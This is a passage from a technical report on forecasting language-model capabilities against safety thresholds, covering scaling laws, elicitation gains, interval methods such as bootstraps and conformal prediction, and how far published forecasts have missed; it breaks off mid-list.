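*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) finds that a high score after fine-tuning on example solutions often fails to predict a high score after reinforcement learning. The loss on held-out reasoning examples and the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds were better predictors. The experiments covered only mathematical reasoning.

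Longer extrapolations have worked in simpler settings. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two video games and extrapolated their performance across up to a 100-fold increase in compute. This worked for Elo ratings, calculated by comparing every pair of agents on the same game levels, but not for the average game score. An Elo rating measures how often one agent beats another, so a developer would still have to convert it into an absolute level of performance to compare it with a threshold. Zheng and colleagues also found that the best model size did not always increase with compute in one of the games, and they argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment.

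### More attempts and longer reasoning

Test-time compute is the compute a model uses when it answers. One way to spend more of it is to let the model try repeatedly. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. This matters for misuse if the user can recognise a successful answer, for example by running code.

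To forecast performance with many attempts, a developer needs to know how p varies across a benchmark's problems, especially the hardest ones, as well as its average. Cheng and colleagues tested a base model on BoxNet, a planning task, where it succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts. If every problem had that same chance of success, 1,024 attempts at each would solve virtually all of them. The model solved 34%, so its successes were concentrated on a minority of problems.

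Reinforcement learning changes this variation in ways the single-attempt score does not show. On BoxNet, training on mathematics raised the single-attempt score to 9.9% and the score with 1,024 attempts to 51%. But Cheng and colleagues found that, more often, the single-attempt score rose while the score with 1,024 attempts fell below the base model's. In those cases, the base model may be more capable for a user with the budget for many attempts.

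Longer reasoning is another use of test-time compute. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time grows. Astra followed this pattern in the Standard harness, where the last three increases in reasoning effort added 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points. A developer who extended that curve would expect a ceiling not far above 63%. But the model scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none, so the apparent ceiling depended on the harness as well as the model.

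### A forecast for agents and its outcome

Forecasters can include some of these later improvements by working from the scores of finished models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of doing this. Each starts from either training compute or release date. Two convert this input directly to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general measure of capability, either an Elo rating based on people's preferences between models' answers, or PC-1, a single number that summarises scores on several benchmarks.

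They backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks by repeatedly fitting them to older models and predicting newer ones. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, for the models that led at the time.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo from release date and then score from Elo, because Elo ratings were available for almost all leading models. Release date is useful because it reflects progress in training methods as well as compute. But a forecast based on release date describes the state of the field, and a developer cannot use it to predict whether a particular training run will cross a threshold.

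They then made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For the low forecast, they ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with two programming shells and a file editor. The high forecast also used the best results from public leaderboards. The difference was already large for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

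The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they were 55% and 66%. The forecast for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research on which the expert baseline is 1, was 0.73.

The leading score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark in February 2026. The high forecast was about 6 points above that, an error in the safe direction. Anyone who used the low forecast to predict the best systems would have underestimated them by 27 points. But the low forecast assumed a simple scaffold, so only a test of newer models in that same scaffold could show whether it was wrong.

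Even the success of the high forecast is hard to interpret. Pimpale and colleagues expected that they might underestimate progress because they had not modelled test-time compute. But faulty tasks in the benchmark may also have lowered scores, and memorised solutions may have raised them. The backtest is also a poor guide to errors in year-ahead forecasts, because some of its test periods lasted only two months and most of its benchmarks were exams rather than agent tasks.

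### Why past errors stop being a guide

A developer can use past forecast errors to set an upper limit on the forecast error for its next model if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new error with any past one would not change the probabilities. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank. With 19 past errors, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so the largest past error is a valid one-sided 95% limit. Conformal prediction, a general method for building intervals from past errors, relies on the same argument.

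A new training method or scaffold breaks this symmetry because it affects the new model but not the old ones. In a hypothetical example, past errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, so the one-sided 95% limit is 8.2 points above the forecast. If a new scaffold adds 5 points to the target's score, the chance that the score exceeds the limit rises from 5% to 26%. If it adds 10 points, the chance is 64%.

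Hindcasts within one model family hold the recipe fixed, so their errors leave out the effect of new methods. Errors from forecasts made before the target existed include that effect. If new methods surprise forecasters by a similar amount in each generation of models, these errors might be roughly exchangeable, but there are few of them, and the next surprise may not be similar in size.

### Allowing for the missing steps

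A developer could add an elicitation term to the forecast, based on past score gains from better set-ups. The cases above give an idea of its size. Comparing their gains in log-odds is fairer than comparing them in percentage points, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

| Model and test | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 62.2% | 1.2 |
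| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, software vulnerabilities | 5% | 71% | 3.8 |

The smallest of these gains would raise a forecast of 12% to 31%, and the largest would raise it to 86%. These cases probably became known because the gains were large, so typical gains may be smaller. Even so, the elicitation term could easily be larger than every other source of error, and four cases are too few to estimate its distribution.

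Barnett and Thiergart raise the more basic objection that no principled method can show that a tester has found the best way to elicit a model's abilities. For misuse, they accept that it may be enough for testers to outperform any likely attacker. But a model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester had brought out.

A developer can also forecast each stage separately, first from pretraining loss to the score after reinforcement learning, then from that score to the score with tools. This shows which stage contributes most of the uncertainty, and the developer can update one stage without redoing the rest. But if each of three stages has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 15%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer would need a limit of about 98.3% for each stage, which takes more data than most stages have. Sol and Astra also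 gained different amounts from similar harness changes, which suggests that the stages interact.

The developer can also measure again after each change, which replaces a long forecast with a short one. For example, METR had judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain risks. It then tested the newer GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and found no changes to the model's tools, architecture or training incentives that would undermine the earlier judgement.

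Re-measurement comes too late to inform the decision to start a training run. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a dangerous capability could appear between two tests. Re-measurement also depends on the developer disclosing what has changed. After release, users can build scaffolds that the developer never tested, so an accurate measurement of the finished system can become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

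## Methods for producing an interval, and how often their intervals hold

No method covers every source of error described so far. Some account only for uncertainty in the fitted curve, while others also account for run-to-run scatter, a wrong formula or differences between model families. They need anywhere from five pilot runs to thousands of published models.

### Bootstraps from the pilot runs

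A bootstrap measures uncertainty by refitting the curve to many altered copies of the pilot data. A residual bootstrap has five steps:

1. Fit the curve and record each pilot run's residual, which is its observed value minus the fitted one.
2. Create an artificial data set by adding a randomly chosen residual to each fitted value.
3. Refit the curve to the artificial data and forecast the target run.
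4. Add another randomly chosen residual to that forecast, to represent the target run's own scatter.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 90% of the results form a 90% prediction interval.

The method assumes that the formula still holds at the target's scale and that runs scatter equally at every scale. A pilot-run bootstrap resamples whole runs instead of residuals, with repeats allowed, which relaxes the second assumption for the fit.

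Both versions work poorly with few runs. With five runs and three fitted constants, the residuals are only about 63% as large as the true scatter, because the fitted curve follows the points too closely. The developer can correct for this by multiplying the residuals by √(5/2). In a pilot-run bootstrap, about 10% of the resamples contain only one or two distinct runs, too few to determine three constants. About a third of the resamples leave out the largest run, which the forecast depends on most.

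Many published intervals omit step 4, so they are confidence intervals rather than prediction intervals. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) uses a shortcut with the same limitation. It calculates how much the forecast changes when each fitted constant changes slightly, combines these effects with the estimated errors in the constants to get a standard error, and multiplies that by a factor from Student's t-distribution.

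*Practical Scaling Laws* warns that confidence intervals like these become more misleading with more pilot runs. The table shows the size of this effect in the earlier straight-line example, for a target at 10^23 FLOP. It assumes that the line continues to the target, the scatter is normal with a known standard deviation σ, and each larger set of runs uses the original five scales equally often.

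| Pilot runs | Half-width of the 95% confidence interval | Chance that it contains the target run's result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8σ | 92% |
| 20 | 1.9σ | 83% |
| 100 | 0.9σ | 57% |

Resampling the wrong unit can make intervals even less reliable. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated tests of AI agents in which each scenario had several configurations and the agent attempted each configuration several times. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained the true overall score only 17% of the time when the bootstrap resampled just the attempts. Coverage rose to 56% when it also resampled the configurations, and to 95% when it resampled the scenarios too. The equivalent mistake with a scaling law is to resample checkpoints as if each were a separate training run.

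Even a correct bootstrap can't reveal a bend in the curve beyond the pilot runs. Zhao and Ren suggest leaving some pilot scales out of the fit and checking the forecast against them. If the errors grow steadily with scale, the slope or the floor may be changing.

### Bayesian fits through both stages

A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of the constants are plausible before the developer sees any pilot results. The pilot results turn the prior into a posterior, which gives the probability of each combination of constants. Combinations that fit the pilot results about equally well all stay in the posterior, so the forecast reflects the differences between their predictions instead of relying on one of them.

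For a two-stage forecast, the developer draws constants for the loss curve from the posterior, calculates the target's loss and adds random scatter. The developer then draws constants for the curve that relates loss to score, converts the loss to a score and adds test noise. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of possible scores, and its percentiles are the limits of the prediction interval.

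In the earlier two-stage example, the forecast loss was 0.70 and the forecast accuracy about 80%. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation is 0.03 for the loss forecast and 0.02 for L₀, the midpoint of the accuracy curve. If the developer treats the loss forecast as exact, the 90% interval for accuracy is 75% to 84%. Including both errors widens it to 70% to 87%, before adding test noise. This assumes the two errors are independent. In practice, both stages use the same pilot runs, so it is better to fit them jointly and keep any correlation between their errors.

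In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) apply Bayesian forecasting to one curve at a time. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the rest of each curve from its beginning. The artificial curves act as the prior and include smooth declines, curves with up to three breaks, and curves that rise for a while before falling again. Given the first points of a real curve, the trained network produces in one step a probability distribution for later points.

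Lee and colleagues compared the network with conventional Bayesian fits of fixed formulas. They scored the forecasts by average log-likelihood, which is higher when a forecast gives more probability to what happened. On 16 curves in which the error falls, rises and falls again, the network scored 2.57, a Bayesian fit of the broken power law scored 1.25, and one of a simple power law scored −10.6. On machine translation curves, which are simpler, the best fixed formula scored higher than the network (3.09 against 2.80). These scores compare the methods but do not measure how often a 90% interval holds.

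The choice of prior also matters for safety. A flat stretch of curve may mean that the model has reached its floor or that a sharp improvement is about to begin. The artificial curves include both cases, so the network can give some probability to a late improvement. But if the last observed segment is already falling, the artificial curves never break again after the forecast starts. Lee and colleagues excluded these later breaks because almost anything could follow one, and allowing for them would make the forecasts too uncertain. In that case, the interval leaves out a sudden acceleration just beyond the pilot runs, which could take a model past a capability threshold.

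### Shared abilities across model families

A developer with few pilot runs can borrow information from other companies' models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* does this with 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks. It assumes that four underlying abilities determine the scores: mathematics, instruction following, common-sense reasoning, and logical and linguistic reasoning. For a model with s parameters and t training tokens, each ability is:

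θ = α + β₁·log s + β₂·log t + β₃·(log s)(log t)

The term α belongs to the family and represents how well its training recipe turns resources into that ability. The β constants are the same for all families. For each benchmark, a logistic curve with a floor for guessing converts a weighted sum of the abilities into an expected score, μ. Actual scores vary around μ with variance:

μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ)

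The constant φ is specific to the benchmark, and a low φ means that similar models get very different scores.

The method builds a 95% prediction interval for a new model by simulating its score many times. Each simulation draws the shared constants from their estimated distribution, the family's α from its posterior given the scores of smaller models in the family, and then a score from the resulting distribution. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the simulated scores. It accounts for estimation error, uncertainty about the family's α and variation between similar models, but it assumes that the formula is correct.

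The test models included the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2. Nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores, but the paper's main results do not give a percentage. The fit included smaller models from the same families, so this tested extrapolation within known families. For a new family, the developer would have to draw α from the distribution across all families, which would give a wider interval.

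Most benchmarks had narrow intervals, but GPQA (graduate-level questions) and MuSR (reasoning about stories) had wider ones. Scores on these two do not rise consistently with the number of parameters, so the method treats much of the variation between models as random. In an invented example with an expected score of 35%, a φ of 500 gives a 95% interval of about 4 points either way, and a φ of 50 gives about 13 points either way.

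### Quantile regression

The methods so far describe how scores vary and then calculate the limits. Quantile regression estimates a limit directly by fitting a curve that a chosen proportion of outcomes, τ, should fall below. It does this by minimizing the pinball loss. For an outcome y and a predicted limit q, the loss is:

- τ(y − q) if the outcome is at or above the limit; and
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.

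With τ = 0.95, the pinball loss is 0.95 for each point an outcome is above the limit and 0.05 for each point it is below. Raising the limit slightly reduces the loss by 0.95 per point for every outcome above it and increases the loss by 0.05 per point for every outcome below it. These effects balance when 5% of outcomes are above the limit, so minimizing the loss gives the 95th percentile.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a neural network in this way to predict five percentiles of a model's future accuracy, from the 10th to the 90th. The network's inputs are the accuracies from the first 20% of a training run and the probabilities that the model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of text. Individual token probabilities are used because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different text.

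The network was trained on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, scored on 66 tasks. Its average error on new runs was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic scaling laws, even though those laws used the true future loss. Most of the gain came from using each run's earlier accuracies; token probabilities accounted for only about 10%.

The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain 80% of outcomes, and it contained 77.6%. A version without the token probabilities reached 74.6%. The test runs included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture, so this is some evidence of coverage beyond the fitted scale. But the 77.6% also includes runs that closely resemble the training data, and coverage may be lower on the harder cases. It also doesn't separate high misses from low ones, so up to 22% of outcomes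 could be above the 90th percentile, instead of the intended 10%.

A developer also can't use this method to decide whether to start a target run, because the method needs the first fifth of that run. It could help them decide whether to continue the run. The evidence so far covers only classification tasks.

### An upper boundary for a given amount of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, use quantile regression to estimate how high a model could score after fine-tuning and other post-training, given its pretraining compute. They collected such scores for thousands of models and fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile on each of six benchmarks. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated 98th percentile is 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 42% on GPQA.

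The boundary reflects many developers' post-training methods, so it includes a source of error that pilot runs of base models leave out. It does not reflect methods first used after the researchers collected the data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, using four periods between 2022 and March 2025.

On four of the six benchmarks, coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even within that range, the share of later models exceeding the boundary could have been anywhere from zero to 4%, which is twice the intended rate. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on the instruction-following test IFEval, too many later models exceeded the boundary in the earliest comparison.

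In a separate analysis of models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary (the 98th percentile) on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. A developer who relied on the early boundary would have badly underestimated what a model of that size could later do.

The tests covered only the range of compute that the earlier and later models shared, so they measured change over time and not extrapolation to larger models. The 98% also refers to all published models, many of which are minor variations on the same base model. A well-funded developer's new model is not a random draw from that population, and its chance of exceeding the boundary could be much higher than 2%.

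### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets the limit from past forecast errors and doesn't need a model of where they came from. The developer fits the curve to one part of the data and measures the forecast errors on another. For scaling forecasts, the errors can come from hindcasts. For a one-sided limit with a miss rate of α, the developer sorts the n past errors from smallest to largest and takes the error at rank:

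k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The upper limit is the new forecast plus the k-th smallest of n past errors, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to the next whole number. If the past and new errors are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 errors. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest past error is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

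A 95% limit needs at least 19 past errors, because k can't be larger than n:

0.95(n + 1) ≤ n, so n ≥ 0.95/0.05 = 19

With 18 errors, the rule sets the limit at the 19th smallest error, which does not exist, so the method gives no finite limit. A 90% limit needs at least 9 errors, and a 99% limit needs at least 99.

Like any prediction limit, this one has 95% coverage only on average over the sets of past errors a developer might have collected. The table shows how often a particular set would give coverage below 90% if the errors were independent.

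| Past errors | Error used for the 95% limit | Chance that true coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest | 14% |
| 39 | Second largest | 9% |
| 59 | Third largest | 6% |
| 99 | Fifth largest | 3% |

A developer who wants a tolerance limit can use the largest of 59 errors instead of the third largest. This gives 95% confidence that the limit covers at least 95% of future errors.

The main advantage of conformal prediction is that a poor formula produces large past errors and therefore a wide interval. The coverage guarantee holds even if the formula is wrong, as long as the new forecast is exchangeable with the old ones. A change in the training recipe or a longer extrapolation can break that condition.

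*Practical Scaling Laws* adapts the method to extrapolation by measuring errors in the direction of the forecast. It sorts the runs by the quantity being extrapolated, such as compute, fits the curve to the lowest 40%, and records the error on every run above that cut. It repeats this with the cut raised in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 85%, and uses the recorded errors to set the limits of its 90% interval for the loss. The intervals were wider for a collection of small language models, which all the tested formulas fitted poorly, than for the Chinchilla runs.

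However, this procedure reuses the same runs. It fits the curve ten times and predicts the largest runs each time, so one unusual run can contribute ten similar errors. Errors on 19 benchmarks from one target run are also not independent, because a model that does better than expected on one benchmark often does so on others. The minimum of 19 should therefore be 19 separate target runs.

A developer can also combine conformal prediction with quantile regression, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* suggests. Here the errors are the differences between past outcomes and their predicted upper limits, and the rank rule gives the amount to add to the next limit. The gap between forecast and limit can then be larger when the forecast is more uncertain, and the added amount corrects for limits that were too low on average.

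### Conformal intervals for the timing of an ability

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested conformal intervals on new training runs. Howe used very small models trained on artificial text and forecast when an ability would appear during a run, not how a larger model would score.

The ability was induction, which lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A simpler attention pattern, in which the model attends to the previous token, formed first. When this pattern reached a set strength, the rule forecast that induction would appear 975 steps later. Howe used 15 of the runs to calibrate a 90% interval, which was about 300 steps wide.

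| Test runs | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 15 other seeds with the same set-up | 15 of 15 |
| A wider model and text with less repetition | 10 of 10 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 |

For the last two tests, Howe publicly fixed the rule before training the models. These tests are stronger evidence than a check on existing runs, but their samples are small. Even 15 out of 15 is compatible with true coverage as low as 82% at the usual 5% level.

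The rule also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of data used in each training step) made the delay about 2.3 times as long, or roughly 2,200 steps, far beyond the interval's upper end of 1,125. Howe then replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one and forecast that induction would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the warning pattern formed. This interval held in all five runs of a further test at a new learning rate.

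The warning pattern also gave false alarms. In one artificial language, it formed in all ten runs that Howe had set up so that induction could not develop. Also requiring an early improvement in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms. Frontier developers would find this approach difficult to copy because, as Howe notes, most capabilities of concern have no known warning pattern and they have only one run to learn from.

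### What each method covers

The table compares the methods by which errors their intervals account for. "Formula" means the error from choosing the wrong curve, and "new family" means the error from forecasting a model family with no earlier results.

| Method | Fit | Formula | Noise | New family | Data needed | Evidence of coverage beyond the fitted scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap without added scatter | Yes | No | No | No | Pilot runs | None in the studies above |
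| Bootstrap with added scatter | Yes | No | Yes | No | Pilot runs | None in the studies above |
| Bayesian network | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | The start of one curve and a prior | Log-likelihood on later points, not coverage |
| Latent abilities | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Scores from many families | Nearly all intervals held for larger models in known families |
| Quantiles from token probabilities | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Many past runs and the first 20% of the target run | 77.6% instead of 80%, including some larger models |
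| Upper boundary by compute | No | No | Yes | Partly | Thousands of finished models | Tested on later models, but not on more compute |
| Split conformal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if past errors include new families | At least 19 past errors for a one-sided 95% limit | Good for timing in small models, but not tested on much larger ones |

A developer with only a handful of pilot runs can use either a bootstrap with added scatter or a Bayesian fit, but both depend heavily on the chosen formula. Conformal prediction is the better choice once the developer has enough hindcasts that extrapolate about as far as the forecast, because it is the only method here that accounts for errors from a wrong formula without requiring the developer to model them first. Quantile regression and latent-ability methods are useful when many published models are available but the developer has few hindcasts of its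 own.

### Scoring width and misses together

Coverage alone is not enough to compare two methods, because an interval from 0% to 100% always holds. The interval score penalizes both width and misses. For an interval from l to u with a nominal miss rate of α, the score is:

- u − l if the outcome is inside the interval;
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if the outcome y is below it; and
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if the outcome is above it.

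Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20, so missing by one point worsens the score as much as widening the interval by 20 points. The score is the sum of the two limits' pinball losses, multiplied by 2/α. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the true percentiles, rather than by deliberately widening or narrowing the interval.

Suppose three methods each produce 90% intervals for the same 20 hindcasts. (The numbers are invented.)

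| Method | Width of each interval | Misses | Coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 points | 2, each by 3 points | 90% | 26 |
| B | 12 points | 4, each by 4 points | 80% | 28 |
| C | 60 points | None | 100% | 60 |

Method A has the best score. Method C never misses, but its intervals are too wide to be of much use.

The interval score penalizes high and low misses equally. For a capability threshold, the pinball loss of the upper limit is more suitable because it ignores the lower limit. At the 95% level, it penalizes an outcome above the upper limit 19 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also report coverage separately for different ranges of compute, because an average pinball loss can hide where a method fails and in which direction.

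With few hindcasts, a single large miss can change the ranking. If one of method A's two misses had been 9 points instead of 3, its average score would have been 32, and method B would have ranked higher despite its lower coverage.

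## How far past forecasts missed

Developers who set intervals from past errors have a short published record to work from, and it mixes two measures. Absolute error is the distance between the forecast and the observed score, in percentage points. Relative error divides that distance by the observed score, so the same miss gives a larger relative error on a hard benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues missed by 1.5 points (a relative error of 13.4%) on LBPP, a coding test, and by 1.9 points (2.4%) on ARC Easy, a set of science questions. Absolute error is more useful if a capability threshold corresponds to a fixed score, because the safety margin below it has to be in points.

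### Early forecasts

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included forecasts of the model's loss and its pass rate on HumanEval, a coding test. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to runs with 1,000 times less compute and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, object that OpenAI fitted only a subset of the problems and could not predict performance on the full set. OpenAI also described a task on which smaller models got worse with scale but GPT-4 did well, so extending the downward trend would have underestimated GPT-4.

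Meta published a two-stage forecast of Llama 3's score on a single benchmark, ARC Challenge. Bhagia and colleagues later made the same kind of forecast for the same benchmark and missed by more than 10 points on both of their target runs. A forecast for one model on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the method.

Other researchers based their forecasts on published models instead of their own pilot runs. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) summarise each model's benchmark scores as a few underlying capabilities and use those to predict other scores. Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) found that average scores across many tasks are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks.

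### The record in points

The table lists later studies that give an average error in points. The extrapolation factor is the target's compute divided by that of the largest pilot run, except for Gadre and colleagues, who divide by the total compute of all their pilot runs.

| Study and target | Extrapolation | Tasks | Average absolute error (points) | Forecast recorded before the target run? | Interval stated? |
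|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues, 6.9B parameters | 20 times | One average over 17 tasks | Less than 1 | No | No |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 7B | 80 times | 8 | 3.8 | Not reported | For the second stage only |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 13B | 200 times | 8 | 4.2 | Not reported | For the second stage only |
| Krajewski and colleagues, several larger models | Up to 6.7 times | 12 | 2.0 | No | No |
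| Xu and colleagues, 70B | Eight smaller models to 70B | 8 | 1.6 | Not reported | No |
| Xu and colleagues, 32B active parameters | Smaller models to 32B | 7 | 3.1 | Not reported | No |

The corresponding relative errors were about 6% for each of Bhagia and colleagues' two targets and 4.7% for Krajewski and colleagues. These figures can't be compared with the 0.2% error of Marin's Delphi forecast, because that was a relative error in loss. Marin did record its forecast in advance, and Pimpale and colleagues did the same with their agent forecasts.

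The smallest error in the table, from Gadre and colleagues, is for the only forecast of an average. Errors on single tasks partly cancel when averaged. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent, with a standard deviation of 4 points each, the error of the average would have a standard deviation of about 1 point. The small error is therefore compatible with single-task errors as large as those of Bhagia and colleagues.

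The average error can also hide large differences between tasks. Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts came within about 2 points for both targets on MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the likely end of a story), PIQA (everyday physics) and Social IQa (social situations). On ARC Easy and ARC Challenge they missed by 8 to 11 points, and all four of those forecasts were too low. A margin of 4 points, the average error, would have been too small for both ARC tests.

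They left out two further tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because small models' results on them were noisy. The forecasts for the 7B target had relative errors of 1.8% on BoolQ and 8.9% on Winogrande, and including both tasks would have left the average at about 6%.

Forecast errors grew as the gap in compute between the pilot runs and the target model widened. Bhagia and colleagues used the same pilot runs to forecast the performance of a 32-billion-parameter model trained with almost 600 times the compute of the largest pilot run. The errors were larger overall, though still within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. When the team instead reduced the pilot compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7B target's, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

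Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated much less far, and their errors still ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The average error across all 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, while the 1.5-point average in their comparison with two-stage methods comes from a separate analysis. They fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and they warn that extrapolation becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that differs between tasks. A developer whose pilot runs are below that level has no comparable record to rely on.

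### How many tasks follow a smooth trend?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* re-examined the 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had selected their 17. It counted a task as predictable if the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this criterion. On the other 28, scores worsened with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

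The paper classified the shapes of curves and did not measure forecast errors, so its result does not mean that forecasts would fail on 61% of tasks. An S-shaped curve counts as irregular, although a developer might be able to fit one if the pilot runs covered enough of the rise. Some tasks may also have been too difficult for the models, the largest of which had 6.9 billion parameters. The result does show how much a favourable selection of tasks can matter. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance, which excludes most abilities that appear only in larger models.

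Trends also changed with choices that seem minor, such as which validation set was used to compare the losses of models trained on different text. The paper compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When loss was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the validation set reversed which group appeared better.

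The experimental setup also affected the trends. The paper compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used and gives three examples where the trends differed, including CommonsenseQA and BoolQ. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction as loss fell in the first team's results but followed a clean trend in the second team's. One difference was that the first team used fewer answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the second team's results because their models covered too narrow a range of loss. A wider range of pilot runs would have fixed this.

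The paper acknowledges that its data come from only two projects and that better techniques may eventually make downstream forecasts reliable. Its conclusion that developers have to check for a trend in their own setup is well supported, and a low error in someone else's hindcast is a poor substitute for that check.

### Do better proxies and task selection help?

One explanation is that many forecasts fail because they use the wrong intermediate measure and treat unlike questions as one task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* supports the first point, since its learned predictor had a lower error than logistic laws across 66 tasks. However, the predictor needs results from the first part of the training run it is forecasting.

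Bhagia and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they made each forecast with three proxies: the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, the loss on ordinary web text from C4, and a cross-entropy that also accounts for the probabilities assigned to wrong answers. The table gives the absolute errors in points, with averages calculated from the rows above.

| Benchmark | Answer loss, 7B | Answer loss, 13B | Web-text loss, 7B | Web-text loss, 13B | Cross-entropy, 7B | Cross-entropy, 13B |
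|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| ARC Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
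| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The average error for the 13B target falls from 4.2 to 2.0 points, or by about half, if each benchmark uses the proxy that worked best on the 7B target. The largest remaining miss is 5.1 points on OpenBookQA, where the best proxy for the 7B target was the worst one for the 13B target. Picking the best proxy for each benchmark after seeing the 13B results would reduce the average error to 1.3 points, but no developer could have made that choice in advance.

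The fairer test still makes the method look better than it should, because the 13B target used only about 2.4 times the compute of the 7B one. The researcher would therefore have chosen the proxies using results from almost the same scale. A developer whose next model will use far more compute than its last large one has less evidence for choosing proxies.

Xu and colleagues address the second part of the reply by grouping questions according to how success on them changes with scale. Their method has four steps:

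1. Ask each small model every question 100 times and record how often it succeeds.
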